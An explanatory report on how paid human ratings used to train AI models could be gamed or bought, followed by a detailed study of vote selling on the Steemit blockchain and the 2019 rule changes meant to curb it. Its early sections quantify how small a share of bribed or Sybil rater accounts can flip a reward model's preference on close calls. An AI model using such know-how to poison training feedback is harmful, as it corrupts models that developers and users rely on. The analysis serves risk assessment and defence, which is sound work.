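# Collusion and purchased influence in paid human feedback for training AI

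## How paid human ratings train a model, and how they can be bought

In paid human feedback, developers hire people to judge an AI model's outputs, then train the model on those judgments. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a predictor of human ratings, then train the model to produce outputs that the predictor scores highly. Before this stage, a language model mostly continues text in the style of its training data, including harmful text. Training on the ratings steers it towards answers that people find helpful, accurate or safe.

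Anyone who can change the ratings can, in principle, change the model. Raters might click through without reading, agree among themselves what to report, let a stranger work under their name, or take money from an outsider who wants the model to answer differently. In the cases documented so far, people gamed feedback to get paid. Buying ratings to alter a model is a different activity, so these cases are only weak evidence about whether it happens.

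### From contract to trained model

A preference label is one rater's report of which of two model outputs is better. Collecting labels starts when a developer finds that its model is weak at, for example, chemistry and pays a labelling vendor (a company such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor that recruits and manages raters) to find chemists. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a magazine investigation that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes this as the usual pattern. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. The contracts in Dzieza's account run to eight figures and come from about half a dozen AI companies.

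The vendor then pays the raters, nearly always as independent contractors. Mercor pays 30,000 of them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an average of roughly $133 per person per day. Pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's reporting. Some 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos on a Mercor project for Meta that paid $21 an hour, until Mercor closed it and offered the same job at $16. This variation probably matters for bribery, since a bribe has to outweigh the earnings a rater would lose if caught, and a rater who expects the project to end next week has less to lose.

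A rater sees the conversation, the candidate answers and the instructions, and marks a preference on a scale. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the result to a binary signal for training. Raters usually do not know whose model they are judging. Managers call the customer "the client", projects have codenames, and contracts forbid workers who discover the customer's name from telling even their colleagues. This secrecy hurts workers, who cannot prove their experience to their next employer, but it also makes bribery harder, because a briber would have to find the right raters when the raters themselves cannot say which model they are training.

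Timing also makes ratings harder to buy. Developers prefer "on-policy" data, meaning comparisons between outputs of the model family they are currently training. An outsider would therefore not know in advance which answers would come up, and would have to pay raters to follow a rule ("prefer whichever answer speaks well of this company") rather than a list of verdicts.

The vendor knows more about its workers than about the model they help train. Mercor runs background checks and has workers install monitoring software, which on one project tracked their time to the second. But workers can switch the software off, and the log doesn't show why they did. One worker in Dzieza's account switched it off to read instructions unpaid, for fear of exceeding the target time. Another did so to ask chatbots for help, which the vendors forbid.

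The next step is quality review, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) identifies two main methods. Reviewers can spot-check a rater's answers against trusted ones on a sample of items, often called gold questions, or they can measure how often raters agree with one another. Coyne argues that the right check depends on the raters' role. If their job is to extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, gold questions make sense, and the developer may overrule anyone who departs from them. But raters chosen to represent the range of views in a population can't be expected to agree much, and penalising dissent would spoil the data. This makes bribery harder to detect, because on an item with no right answer, a rater who sincerely prefers B and one who was bribed to choose it submit the same label.

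The developer uses the batch to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, and then uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. At this point the developer learns something about the batch as a whole. Lambert says that teams hope to see the data improving the model by week four or five, and expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. So a developer would probably notice a batch that made its test results worse, but might well miss one that shifted the model's answers on a subject nobody was testing.

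People outside the company see almost none of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick had already complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that developers rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously, even though the ratings take effect through these models.

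Developers have worried about the vendors, though not always about the raters. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025 and hired away its chief executive, rival labs left because they doubted that Scale would stay neutral, according to Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (2025). The departures are evidence of distrust, not tampering, and several large customers later came back. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at labelling vendors had also exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and had used models outside their assigned work. These problems concern what contractors could get out of the models rather than what they might put into the training data.

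### Experts and rubrics

Preference labels are a crude signal. Models trained on them pick up superficial habits, such as congratulating the user on an excellent point, and using expert raters often just makes the model sound more expert. Labs have therefore been paying professionals to write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. In an example OpenAI published for a medical benchmark, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 further criteria. Dzieza and Field report that a single rubric can take ten hours or more to write, and that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of them per training run. They put the labs' total spending on data in 2025 at over $10 billion, a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders.

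Some workers write rubrics, others grade those rubrics, and others apply them to model answers or write the ideal answer that a rubric describes. Companies also still use human ratings. Surge AI's founder Edwin Chen told Dzieza and Field that demand for the older kinds of data keeps growing alongside demand for the new. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, lists "preference selection" first among the jobs Anthropic gives to workers from data platforms.

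A corrupt rubric would affect more answers than a corrupt label, because a criterion can score every answer the model tries for that prompt during training, while a label records only one comparison. It would also be easier to catch, because a reviewer can read a criterion and question why it is there, but a bare label comes with no reasons. Omissions are probably harder to catch. If a rubric for investment advice doesn't require a warning about fees, a reviewer reading it would see nothing suspicious.

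### How labels set the reward

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. WalkingLabs' *Reward Models*, a teaching text, gives the standard form. If the reward model scores two answers to the same prompt rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is one half. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to one. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

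Training sets the gap by penalising the reward model for assigning low probability to the actual labels. If many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer A, the average penalty is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)), where d is the gap rA − rB and σ(d) is the probability above. The slope of the penalty with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the penalty is lowest when the predicted share σ(d) equals the observed share p. Solving for the gap gives d = ln(p/(1 − p)). If 60% of honest raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

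If a share f of the raters always report B, while the rest still split 60 to 40, A's share falls to 0.6(1 − f). The preference reverses when f exceeds one sixth, because A's share is then below one half. The same number of raters labelling at random would pull A's share towards one half but could never push it below.

| Share of raters not judging honestly | A's share and gap if they always report B | A's share and gap if they label at random |
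|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 0.41 | 60%, 0.41 |
| 10% | 54%, 0.16 | 59%, 0.36 |
| One sixth | 50%, 0 | 58.3%, 0.34 |
| 25% | 45%, −0.20 | 57.5%, 0.30 |

The one-sixth threshold changes with the share of honest raters who prefer the answer. If that share is p, and p is above one half, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p). An answer that 90% of honest raters prefer therefore keeps its majority until about 44% of the pool has been bought to vote against it, while an answer that 51% prefer loses its majority at about 2%. This makes close calls cheap to flip. Honest raters are presumably more often closely divided on questions of taste or politics than on arithmetic, and those are also the questions an outsider might pay to influence.

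The effect of bribed raters depends partly on how the developer pools ratings. Coyne distinguishes passing on the percentage from passing on a yes or no. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, bribes have no effect until they reach enough raters to flip it. With many raters per item, bribing 10% of them changes nothing in the 60 to 40 case, but bribing 20% turns a win for A into a win for B.

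All of this assumes that several people judge each item, and Coyne's description of the pipeline includes a pooling step only when more than one person did. When an item gets a single label, one rater decides it, and a reviewer has no second label to compare. The damage to the model is usually limited, because a reward model is a single network fitted to a great many comparisons, and honest labels on similar items counteract the false one. But if a buyer's raters handled a large part of the items on some narrow subject, honest labels would do little to counteract the false ones.

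### Four things that can go wrong

Shirking means submitting ratings without doing the work of judging. Shirkers want to earn the same money for less effort, and no third party pays them. If they choose at random, their ratings add noise that blurs the training signal, as described in the right-hand column of the table. If they all hand the work to the same chatbot, the harm is worse because their errors point the same way.

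Collusion here means that raters coordinate their reports to earn more. It becomes tempting when a vendor pays raters for agreeing with each other, because raters who settle on a common answer can agree perfectly without reading anything. They need not care which answer wins, but a pact always to choose the longer one would still teach the model to be long-winded as a side effect.

When an account is sold, the buyer wants the wages available to someone with the seller's verified identity or qualifications, and the seller wants cash for an account that may otherwise sit idle. Reports from the labelling industry describe this trade. It can also put several accounts in one person's hands. Accounts that one person controls but presents as different people are called Sybil accounts. They defeat checks based on agreement between raters, because three matching labels from three accounts may be one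 person's opinion. Most buyers presumably just want to work, but the same accounts would suit someone who wanted to influence the ratings. A market in accounts therefore makes purchased influence cheaper, although selling an account is not itself an instance of it.

Purchased influence is when an outsider pays for ratings, votes or accounts to change the result. The buyer cares which answer wins, and would accept a loss on the ratings to influence what the trained model later does. This is the kind of harm on the left of the table, where a modest share of raters can reverse a preference. Unlike in the other three behaviours, the buyer can't easily check that they got what they paid for, because a bribed rater can take the money and then rate honestly, and the buyer never sees the label. Screenshots might prove which rating the rater gave, but the vendor's monitoring software could record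 the rater taking them.

Vote selling on crypto social platforms such as Steemit is a useful comparison because people there also take payment for a judgement that has no known right answer. Votes on these platforms decide how much cryptocurrency an author receives. Unlike with paid ratings, each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, and a public ledger records every vote, so buyers can confirm delivery and researchers can count the sales afterwards.

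## Vote selling on Steemit, measured from its public ledger

Steemit is a blogging site, launched in 2016, that pays users in cryptocurrency for writing posts and voting on them. Its public ledger, a blockchain called Steem, records users' posts, votes and payments to each other. Steemit apparently never published its reward rules in full, so Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked them out from the source code. They then searched the ledger for votes that post authors appeared to have bought.

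### How Steemit paid authors and voters

The blockchain created new tokens, called STEEM, at a steady rate and put most of them into a reward pool for posts. In August 2018 the pool received about 53,800 STEEM a day, or roughly $134,500 at the exchange rate Li and Palanisamy used. Each post collected votes for seven days and then received a share of the pool in proportion to the weight of its votes.

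A vote's weight depended on the voter's stake. Users who locked STEEM into the platform held it as "Steem Power" and could withdraw it only in 13 weekly instalments. A vote from someone with 10,000 Steem Power had a hundred times the weight of a vote from someone with 100. Splitting a stake across several accounts did not increase its total voting weight.

Voting also used up a user's voting power. A full-strength vote used about 2% of it, and 20 percentage points came back each day, so a user could cast about ten full votes a day (one every 2.4 hours) or many more weak ones. Voting power stopped growing once it was full, and a user who still didn't vote was losing potential income. Large holders therefore had a reason to get their votes cast even if they had no interest in reading blogs.

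From 2016 to 2018, 75% of a post's payout went to its author and 25% to the people who had voted for it, whom Steemit called curators. (A later rule change made the split even.) Each curator received this share of the curators' money:

(√(b + r) − √b) / √T × min(t/30, 1)

Here b is the weight already on the post when the curator votes, r is the weight the curator adds, T is the final total and t is the post's age in minutes. The square roots favour people who vote early for posts that later become popular. Suppose a post ends up with a total weight of 100, all of it added after the first half hour. Whoever added the first 25 gets √25/√100, or half, of the curators' money, while whoever added the last 25 gets about 13%.

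The final factor penalizes votes cast in the first 30 minutes and was meant to stop bots from voting before anyone could read the post. A curator who voted after one minute kept a thirtieth of the reward, and the author got the rest. One line of Li and Palanisamy's paper has 20 instead of 30, but the paper's example and data both fit 30. Monteoliva Mosteiro's *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation* (2018) also gives 30, taken from the source code.

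These rules allowed people to vote for themselves. Monteoliva Mosteiro calculated that a holder who spent every vote on their own dummy posts would have increased their stake by 19% in a year, assuming conditions stayed as they were in late July 2018. The formula and inputs printed beside that number give about 26%. The 19% figure results if the holder keeps only the author's 75% of each payout, but a holder who was the only voter on their own post would also collect the curators' 25%.

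### Buying a vote from a bid bot

A bid bot was an automated account that sold its votes to authors. To buy a vote, an author sent the bot STEEM or Steem Dollars (SBD, a token meant to trade at one US dollar), with a link to the post in the memo field. The documentation for *steem bot*, a programming library for such accounts, describes memo links as common practice. The bot collected bids until its voting power had recovered, which usually took 2.4 hours, then divided one full vote among the bidders in proportion to their bids. In an example from the maker of *Dr. Otto*, one of these bots, Alice bids 4 SBD and Bob bids 2, so Alice gets two thirds of the vote and Bob gets one third.

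The pool paid out on the post seven days after publication, including whatever the bot's vote had added. The bot collected the bids and its curation reward, then paid some of this income as rent to the large holders whose stake it was voting with. Steem let users lend their voting weight to another account while keeping ownership of the tokens, and a lender who ended the loan got the stake back in a week.

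Bot operators published their terms of sale. The bot advertised in *delegate and earn daily passive earnings* accepted bids of 0.05 to 999 tokens on posts between 20 minutes and three and a half days old, and refunded bids it couldn't accept. The minimum age protected the bot's income, since an immediate vote would have given its curation reward to the author.

In *What is a bid-bot?*, the Steemit user verodato gives the example of a vote worth $100, of which $75 goes to authors and $25 to the bot. Bidders in a round split the vote in proportion to their bids, so each gets the same return per dollar bid, which is $75 divided by the total bids.

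| Total bids in the round | Authors receive | Authors' profit or loss | Return per dollar bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (one bidder) | $75 | +$50 | $3.00 |
| $75 | $75 | 0 | $1.00 |
| $125 | $75 | −$50 | $0.60 |

An author therefore profited whenever total bids came to less than three quarters of the vote's value. A bidder couldn't be sure of a profit, because later bids in the same round reduced everyone's share. When a reader asked how to get a better deal, verodato suggested waiting until demand was low.

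These profits came from the other authors on the site, because the pool was a fixed size and each purchased vote moved tokens away from posts without them. This rebate is specific to Steemit, and someone who bribed a person rating AI outputs would get nothing back.

Selling votes also makes sense for the owner of the stake. If bids total $75, the bot takes in $75 plus its $25 curation reward. That $100 is exactly what the owner could have earned by self-voting, and nobody has to write junk posts. If bids go higher, selling earns more than self-voting. The returns from renting out stake look consistent with this. In *The return of the bid-bot*, verodato calculated what lenders earned from postpromoter, then the bot with the most valuable vote. The annualised return had been falling and reached 24% in June 2018, close to the self-voting returns above, although one return is in dollars and the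 other in tokens.

Verodato's explanation for why anyone would join a round with $125 of bids is that bots were partly an advertising business, because a big vote lifted a post onto the "trending" page, where more people would see it. The bot with the 20-minute rule had a "ROI limit" of −10%, which apparently meant that its buyers always paid more than they would get back. Buyers who accepted a loss to change a ranking are closer to purchased influence in AI feedback than buyers who wanted a share of the pool. People who paid for downvotes are closer still. Monteoliva Mosteiro notes that anyone could hire a bid bot to push another user's posts out of sight, and the buyer got nothing from the pool for that. Nobody seems to have counted either group.

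### What the ledger shows

Li and Palanisamy collected all 539.8 million operations that 1.12 million users made on the blockchain from March 2016 to the end of August 2018. To find vote sales, they looked for cases where an author sent someone a payment whose memo contained only a link to one of the author's own recent posts, and the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication.

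Of 18,172,530 transfers, 5,031,737 had such a memo, and 2,939,051 also had the matching vote. Li and Palanisamy count those with both, 16.17% of all transfers, as suspected sales. The busiest seller made 113,068 suspected sales and took in nearly $1 million, or a little under $9 a sale. At ten full votes a day, an account active for the whole period could have cast only about 8,900 full votes, so this seller must have been splitting each one into a dozen or more smaller votes.

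The 16% is a share of payments and is a poor guide to the share of votes that authors had bought. Steemit users cast more than 21 million votes on posts in August 2018 alone, so the flagged sales were a small fraction of all votes by number. They were probably a much larger fraction by weight, because bots voted with stake from some of the richest accounts on the platform. The 16% is also an average over 30 months, so it doesn't show any growth in vote selling.

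Li and Palanisamy traced the stake lent to the 30 highest-earning suspected bots and the rent paid in return, and found that most of the bots had several suppliers. The top supplier earned more than $1.5 million from lending stake. According to the paper, the same user was also behind the leading "witness", one of the 21 elected operators who run the blockchain. By February 2018, lenders had lent postpromoter more than $10 million of stake.

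The people with the most voting weight mostly rented it out and let someone else find buyers, agree a price and cast the vote. The nearest equivalent in paid feedback would be a broker who controlled many rater accounts, but the broker would need people or software to do the rating, whereas a bid bot only had to send a vote.

### How far to trust the matching rule

Account names provide one good check on the rule, which doesn't use them. Most of the suspected sellers that Li and Palanisamy plotted had names containing words such as "boost", "promote", "whale" or "upvote". These accounts were presumably not hiding what they did. But the paper gives no error rate for the flagged transfers, and the rule could flag transfers that didn't buy votes and miss ones that did.

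Matching payments to votes misses any sale that leaves a different trace. Li and Palanisamy point out that sellers could ask for payment in Bitcoin or a privacy-preserving currency, in which case the Steem ledger would show a vote with no payment. The method would also miss a subscription that covered a month of votes, or a sale in which one account took the money and another cast the vote. Some of the roughly 2.1 million payments with a link but no matching vote may be sales of this last kind, though others must be bids that bots refused. Sellers on Steemit had little reason to hide, since the platform allowed the trade, but a person bribing AI raters would have good reason to and could pay outside any system the vendor can see.

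The rule may also catch innocent payments. An author might send a fee and a link to enter a writing contest, whose organisers then vote for the entries they like. Someone might tip a regular reader who would have voted for the post anyway. The rule also doesn't test whether the recipient is a bot, so "suspected bots" may include people who sold votes by hand. I expect these false matches to be a minority because the rule requires a rigid format, a bare link followed by a vote from the payee, but this is a guess, since nobody measured the rate.

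The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts. Li and Palanisamy converted every payment at the median price for January to August 2018, $1 for one SBD and about $2.50 for one STEEM, but real prices varied widely. *The role of cryptocurrency in the dynamics of blockchain-based social networks* (Ba, Zignani and Gaito, 2022) reports that SBD reached about $13 at times, and that STEEM peaked in December 2017 and then mostly fell. A bid of 10 SBD, which Li and Palanisamy count as $10, could therefore have been worth as much as $130 on the day it was made. A bid in STEEM in August 2018, after months of falling prices, was worth less than they assume. The seller's $1 million and the lender's $1.5 million could be too high or too low, and finding out which would require the date and currency of each payment. Verodato used historical prices for postpromoter, so the two sets of dollar figures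 aren't directly comparable.

### A one-day count of the bots

A rougher estimate started from the sellers instead of the payments. In *24 hrs analysis of Bid-Bot usage in Steemit*, posted on Steemit, the user FireDream (2018) took a public list of 99 bid bots and kept the 19 that accounted for about 95% of the bots' combined voting value. Over 24 hours on 22 and 23 May 2018, those 19 cast 3,297 votes for 2,225 posts by 1,488 authors. The votes were worth 11,302 STEEM, about 23% of what FireDream estimated the pool received that day.

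This figure comes closer than the share of transfers to measuring how much of the reward money was directed by purchased votes. Its similarity to Li and Palanisamy's 16% is a coincidence, since it is a share of money and theirs is a share of payments. The 23% also includes the bots' own curation rewards. If authors received 75% of it, purchased votes directed about 17% of the pool to the people who bought them.

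A single day is a small sample, and FireDream chose the 19 bots by how much their votes could be worth, not by how much they sold. But this method counts a listed bot's votes however the buyer paid, so it includes some sales that the matching rule misses. It leaves out sellers who weren't on the list and wrongly includes any votes the bots gave away.

About 52% of the buyers were small accounts with less than 100 Steem Power, and they received around a quarter of the purchased vote value. Half of the total value went to 163 posts, or 7.3% of those the bots voted for. It looks like many people tried the service cheaply while a few spent heavily on it.

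Whether buying votes was profitable probably depended on the buyer. *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion* (Mishra) finds that authors who bought votes received $29 a week more in rewards than those who didn't, but that the less productive buyers may have lost money after paying for the votes. It also finds that the quality of contributions declined as more authors took part. By contrast, *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform* (Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) finds that more bot activity went together with more human activity, although the link weakened as a post gathered votes. Both findings can be true, since a site can become busier while its posts get worse. Neither shows how many readers were misled by purchased votes.

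### Votes without payments

Authors could also get votes by trading favours, and voters could earn money without judging the posts. Li and Palanisamy plotted the voting weight posts received in each second after publication, counting all voters, not just suspected bots. The weight peaked at six seconds and at 1,803 seconds. The second peak falls in the first block after the 30-minute penalty ends, so it almost certainly came from software that timed its votes to maximise curation rewards. Users with very small stakes contributed least to the peaks.

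The six-second peak is harder to explain. Li and Palanisamy take it as a sign that many people were still trying to vote early. But under the penalty, a vote cast at six seconds kept only 1/300 of its curation reward, and the rest went to the author. Voting that early therefore earned a curator very little, though it was a very good way to send money to an author, including oneself. I suspect that automatic self-votes and votes for friends account for a good part of the peak, but the plot doesn't show them separately. Nobody except the author can have known what the post said within six seconds.

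Voting by formula was evidently profitable. In July 2018, according to Monteoliva Mosteiro, eight of the ten accounts that earned the most from curation were voting bots. Some bots picked posts with features that tended to attract votes, such as a picture or the word "steem". Ba and colleagues find that the users with the highest rewards relied more on voting than on writing. *A Graph-Based Socioeconomic Analysis of Steemit* (Guidi, Michienzi and Ricci, 2020) likewise finds that the richest users weren't the most socially active, and suggests that they made their money by other means. Voting by formula is mostly shirking, but it can become collusion, because the square-root formula pays early voters more when others later vote for the same post. A group that always votes for the same posts can therefore raise its members' earnings, whichever posts it chooses.

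In a voting ring, several users agree to vote for one another's posts. Monteoliva Mosteiro explains that one large holder could also build a ring alone by lending stake to Sybil accounts and having them vote for each other. This added no voting weight, but it made self-votes look like votes from other people. Steem's rules did not prevent this. Users suggested reducing the weight of a vote each time the same person voted for the same author.

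It is unclear how common vote-swapping rings were, because swapped votes leave no payment to match. The preprint *User Voting Behaviour in reward-based Social Networks* covers two and a half years of Steemit activity and finds that reciprocity was the factor most correlated with whom people voted for, while an author's record of attracting high rewards mattered little. Rings would produce this pattern, but so would users returning votes out of courtesy. The preprint attributes the pattern to social norms, which is closer to the second explanation.

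Researchers have looked for rings directly on EOSIO, another blockchain with stake-weighted voting, where accounts vote for the operators who earn money by producing blocks. *Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (2022) treats each account as a point and each vote as a line between two points. Most of the network forms stars, with many voters around one candidate and few links among the voters, while a suspected gang appears as a near-clique, in which almost everyone has voted for almost everyone else. The method finds near-cliques among the candidates, then weights the links by how intensely each pair votes together to identify likely gangs.

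The same approach could work on Steemit's posts, but a tight cluster is much weaker evidence than a payment followed by a vote. When Li and Palanisamy mapped money transfers among Steemit's witnesses and their backers, one dense cluster stood out. They read the members' profiles and found that it was a community of Korean users.

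## What models and rule changes show about stopping vote selling

We can't learn from counting sales on a ledger how many dishonest votes it takes to spoil a ranking, or how a platform could stop the trade. Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues studied the damage in *A Puff of Steem* (2019, first circulated in 2018), using a mathematical model of Steemit and a simulation. In August 2019 Steem changed its reward rules, partly to make vote selling less profitable, and users tracked what happened to the bots.

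### A model of ranking by votes

In the model, a group of voters faces a fixed list of posts. Each voter has an opinion of each post, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (excellent), and a post's true worth is the sum of everyone's opinions. Voters take turns. Because their attention is limited, they read only the top few posts on the current list and vote for the one they like best, with a strength equal to their opinion of it. Each vote uses up some of the voter's voting power, which recovers slowly, and the model then re-sorts the list by total votes. The voting system passes the test if the final list ranks the posts by true worth.

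In symbols, there are N voters, M posts and R rounds, and each voter acts once per round. A post's ideal score is l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N, where lᵢ is voter i's opinion of it. Voter i has a fixed stake SPᵢ and voting power VPᵢ, which starts at 1. A vote of strength w adds

SPᵢ × (a × VPᵢ × w + b)

to the post's score, and lowers VPᵢ by the amount in brackets. On Steem, a is 0.02 and b is 0.0001. Voting power recovers by a small amount, called regen, each round. A ranking passes the test at level t if its top t posts are the t best, in the right order. (The printed definition only compares the top t posts with each other, which any list would pass at t = 1, but the proofs use this stricter version.)

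Kiayias and colleagues prove two results about voters who are all honest:

- If any two voters have different stakes, there is some list of posts for which the wrong post finishes first.
- If all stakes are equal, the whole ranking is always correct when R − 1 ≥ (M − 1) × ⌈(a + b)/regen⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Otherwise, there is some list for which the wrong post finishes first.

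The condition is met if voters have time to recover their full voting power between votes. Recovery takes 2,895 rounds of three seconds each, or about 2.4 hours, and the seven-day voting period has 201,600 rounds. That is enough time for 69 recoveries between votes, so honest voters with equal stakes can reliably rank up to 70 posts. With more posts, they cast some votes at reduced power, and a post's score depends partly on when they voted on it. Seventy posts is very few for a site where 19 bots voted for 2,225 posts in one day.

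Unequal stakes can make the post with the lower ideal score win. Suppose Ann has a stake of 3 and Ben has a stake of 1. Ann rates post X at 1 and post Y at 1/3, while Ben rates X at 0 and Y at 1. Y has the higher ideal score, 1.33 to X's 1. But when ratings are weighted by stake, ignoring b and the drain on voting power, X wins with 3 points to Y's 2.

These are worst cases, so they show that the wrong post can win but not how often it does. The result about unequal stakes also follows almost directly from how the model defines worth. The ideal score counts everyone's opinion equally, whereas Steemit weighted votes by stake. Someone who thinks large holders should have more say would not consider X's win a mistake.

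### How many dishonest voters it takes

Kiayias and colleagues began the simulation with 100 honest voters and 100 posts, giving the voters equal stakes and enough rounds for everyone to vote at full power. They then added between 1 and 100 selfish voters, who all voted only for the same post. Every voter rated this post at 0, and it started at the bottom of the list.

With few selfish voters the worthless post gained nothing, but at around 50 it quickly rose past all the honest posts. This threshold probably comes from how the simulation generated opinions. Honest voters' ratings were random numbers between 0 and 1, so an average post would collect about 50 points from 100 voters, and nearly all posts would score between 43 and 57. Each selfish voter gives the worthless post a full point, so about 50 of them can lift it above the rest. If honest voters rated a typical post at 0.2, about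 20 selfish voters would be enough.

One selfish voter ruined most of the ordering but could not push the worthless post up. The ordering probably suffered because the ideal score includes the selfish voter's opinions of the honest posts, but that voter never votes on them. Many posts have nearly equal scores, so even one missing vote can change their order. The test is also strict, since a list with its top two posts swapped fails even if the rest is perfect. The threshold of 50 is more relevant to someone trying to buy a particular outcome.

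On Steemit the threshold would apply to stake rather than people, so one bot with enough rented stake could have passed it alone. The model has no payments or vote prices, so it can be used to study the effect of purchased votes but not whether anyone would sell them. No redesign could remove the problem completely because, by Gibbard's theorem on voting, any non-trivial system of this kind sometimes lets someone gain by voting dishonestly.

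### What Steem changed in 2019

On 27 August 2019 Steem went through its 21st "hard fork", a software upgrade that changes a blockchain's rules. Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* (2019) lists three changes to the rewards. Authors and curators would split each payout equally instead of 75/25, a new reward curve would favour posts that earned more than about 20 STEEM, and users would get some free downvotes. In an earlier post, *Improving the Economics of Steem*, the company named self-voting and lending stake to bid bots among the problems to be solved. It argued that the three changes had to be made together, and acknowledged that they could not eliminate this behaviour.

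If we ignore other voters, a buyer and seller who cooperate under the new split together collect the entire payout that the vote adds to a post, because the buyer gets the author's share and the seller gets the curator's. An honest voter who supports someone else's post gets only the curator's share.

| | Before (75/25) | After (50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller together | V | V |
| Honest voter | 0.25V | 0.5V |
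| Extra gain from selling | 0.75V | 0.5V |

Vote selling and self-voting therefore went from paying four times as much as honest curation to paying twice as much. The user trafalgar, who proposed the change and openly admitted to self-voting, made the same calculation in *EIP FAQ* (2019). If curators receive a share c of the payout, the gain from selling is (1 − c)V, which disappears only when authors get nothing. A commenter on trafalgar's post reported that Golos, an offshoot of Steem, let users set the curators' share as high as 90% and still had vote buying. The formula predicts this, though the report is only one person's account.

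Steem also cut the reward pool from 75% to 65% of newly created tokens. All else equal, a vote once worth 100 STEEM was now worth about 87. Using that vote for honest curation earned 43 STEEM, up from 25, and the extra gain from selling it fell from 75 to 43.

The new split worked by reducing the rebate that vote buyers received from the pool. Paid feedback for AI has no equivalent of this change, because someone who pays a bribe there gets no rebate.

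### The new curve and free downvotes

Under the old rules, a post's payout was proportional to the weight of its votes. *Reward Curve Deep Dive*, a post by the Steemit engineer vandeberg, proposed the curve n²/(n + 1), where n is the weight. Two units of weight on a single post then earn 4/3, while one unit on each of two posts earns 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. For popular posts the curve is almost a straight line, so the bonus for adding more votes fades.

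The aim was to make abuse easier to see. A self-voter would lose money by spreading votes over hundreds of tiny posts and attract attention by concentrating them on a few. The version Steem adopted was milder than vandeberg's formula. According to jga's *Complete guide to understand rewards in HF21* (2019), a vote on a post with no other votes counted half as much as a vote on a very popular one. For popular posts, this worked like a fixed charge of about 5.7 STEEM per post. A self-voter who cut back from 60 large posts a day to 10 would avoid 50 of these charges, saving about 285 STEEM a day.

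The same curve could also encourage people to use bid bots. In jga's example, spending 700 STEEM on votes for one post earns 34 STEEM more than spending 100 on each of seven posts. Users replying to Steemit's announcement complained that most posts never reached 20 STEEM without a bot, so small authors would now need bots more than ever. Whether the curve discouraged vote selling therefore depended on other users noticing the promoted posts and voting them down.

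Before the hard fork, downvoting used up voting power that could have earned curation rewards. The hard fork gave each user a separate downvote allowance equal to a quarter of their normal voting power, enough for about five full downvotes every two days. If a self-voter collects V, a downvoter with the same stake can now remove 0.25V without giving up curation rewards. Two such downvoters leave the self-voter with 0.5V, which is what honest curation would have paid. Trafalgar, a self-voter, predicted that self-voters would be "destroyed" by the change.

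Free downvotes still take effort, and the target may retaliate. The tokens taken from an abuser go back to the pool and benefit everyone with votes on other posts, including other abusers, so the downvoter gets only a small part of the benefit. Downvoters on Steemit could at least see whose posts had bought votes. AI raters don't normally see each other's labels, so a vendor would have to police them itself or show raters one another's work.

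### What happened to the bots

Large holders did start downvoting more. *Tumbleweed for Sale / DV+Comment+Bid-Bot data* (2019), by Asher, a Steemit user who tracked the ledger, adds up the stake behind each day's downvotes, adjusted for their strength. Averaging its daily figures gives the following.

| Period in 2019 | Downvotes a day | Stake used a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–26 August | about 2,900 | 32 million Steem Power |
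| 28 August–1 September | about 3,300 | 68 million |
| 3–6 September | about 4,300 | 109 million |

(The table leaves out the day of the hard fork and 2 September, when there were technical problems.) Stake use more than tripled while the number of downvotes rose by half, so the average downvote had more than twice as much stake behind it as before.

Stake lent to the bots fell much less. In *Are delegations to bid-bots falling since the recent hard fork?*, Asher found that the borrowed stake of 11 bots fell from 23.6 million Steem Power on 6 August to 19.8 million about three weeks after the hard fork. Asher calls this a drop of 19%, but the figures give 16%. Borrowed stake had also become a poor measure of vote selling, because some bots were using it for other things. Two bots, with 4.8 million Steem Power between them, were using their free downvotes against accounts considered abusive.

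Income from selling votes seems to have fallen too. Asher charted payments to the more popular bots and found them declining by early September. A user who wanted the sellers gone later described them as "torn down" in the post *NewSteem Onslaught Continues as Vote Sellers Capitulate*. Payments could be expected to fall somewhat even if the bots sold just as many votes, because a buyer looking for a profit won't pay more than the author's share. The new split and smaller pool together cut that share by about 42%.

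Downvotes probably put off some buyers as well. OCD, a curation project that had run one of the 11 bots, stopped selling votes and began downvoting posts with purchased votes. It spared authors who gave up enough of their reward to make no profit, so people could still pay for publicity but not for a share of the pool. The campaign also hurt good authors, because some users had set up automatic downvotes that hit them without explanation.

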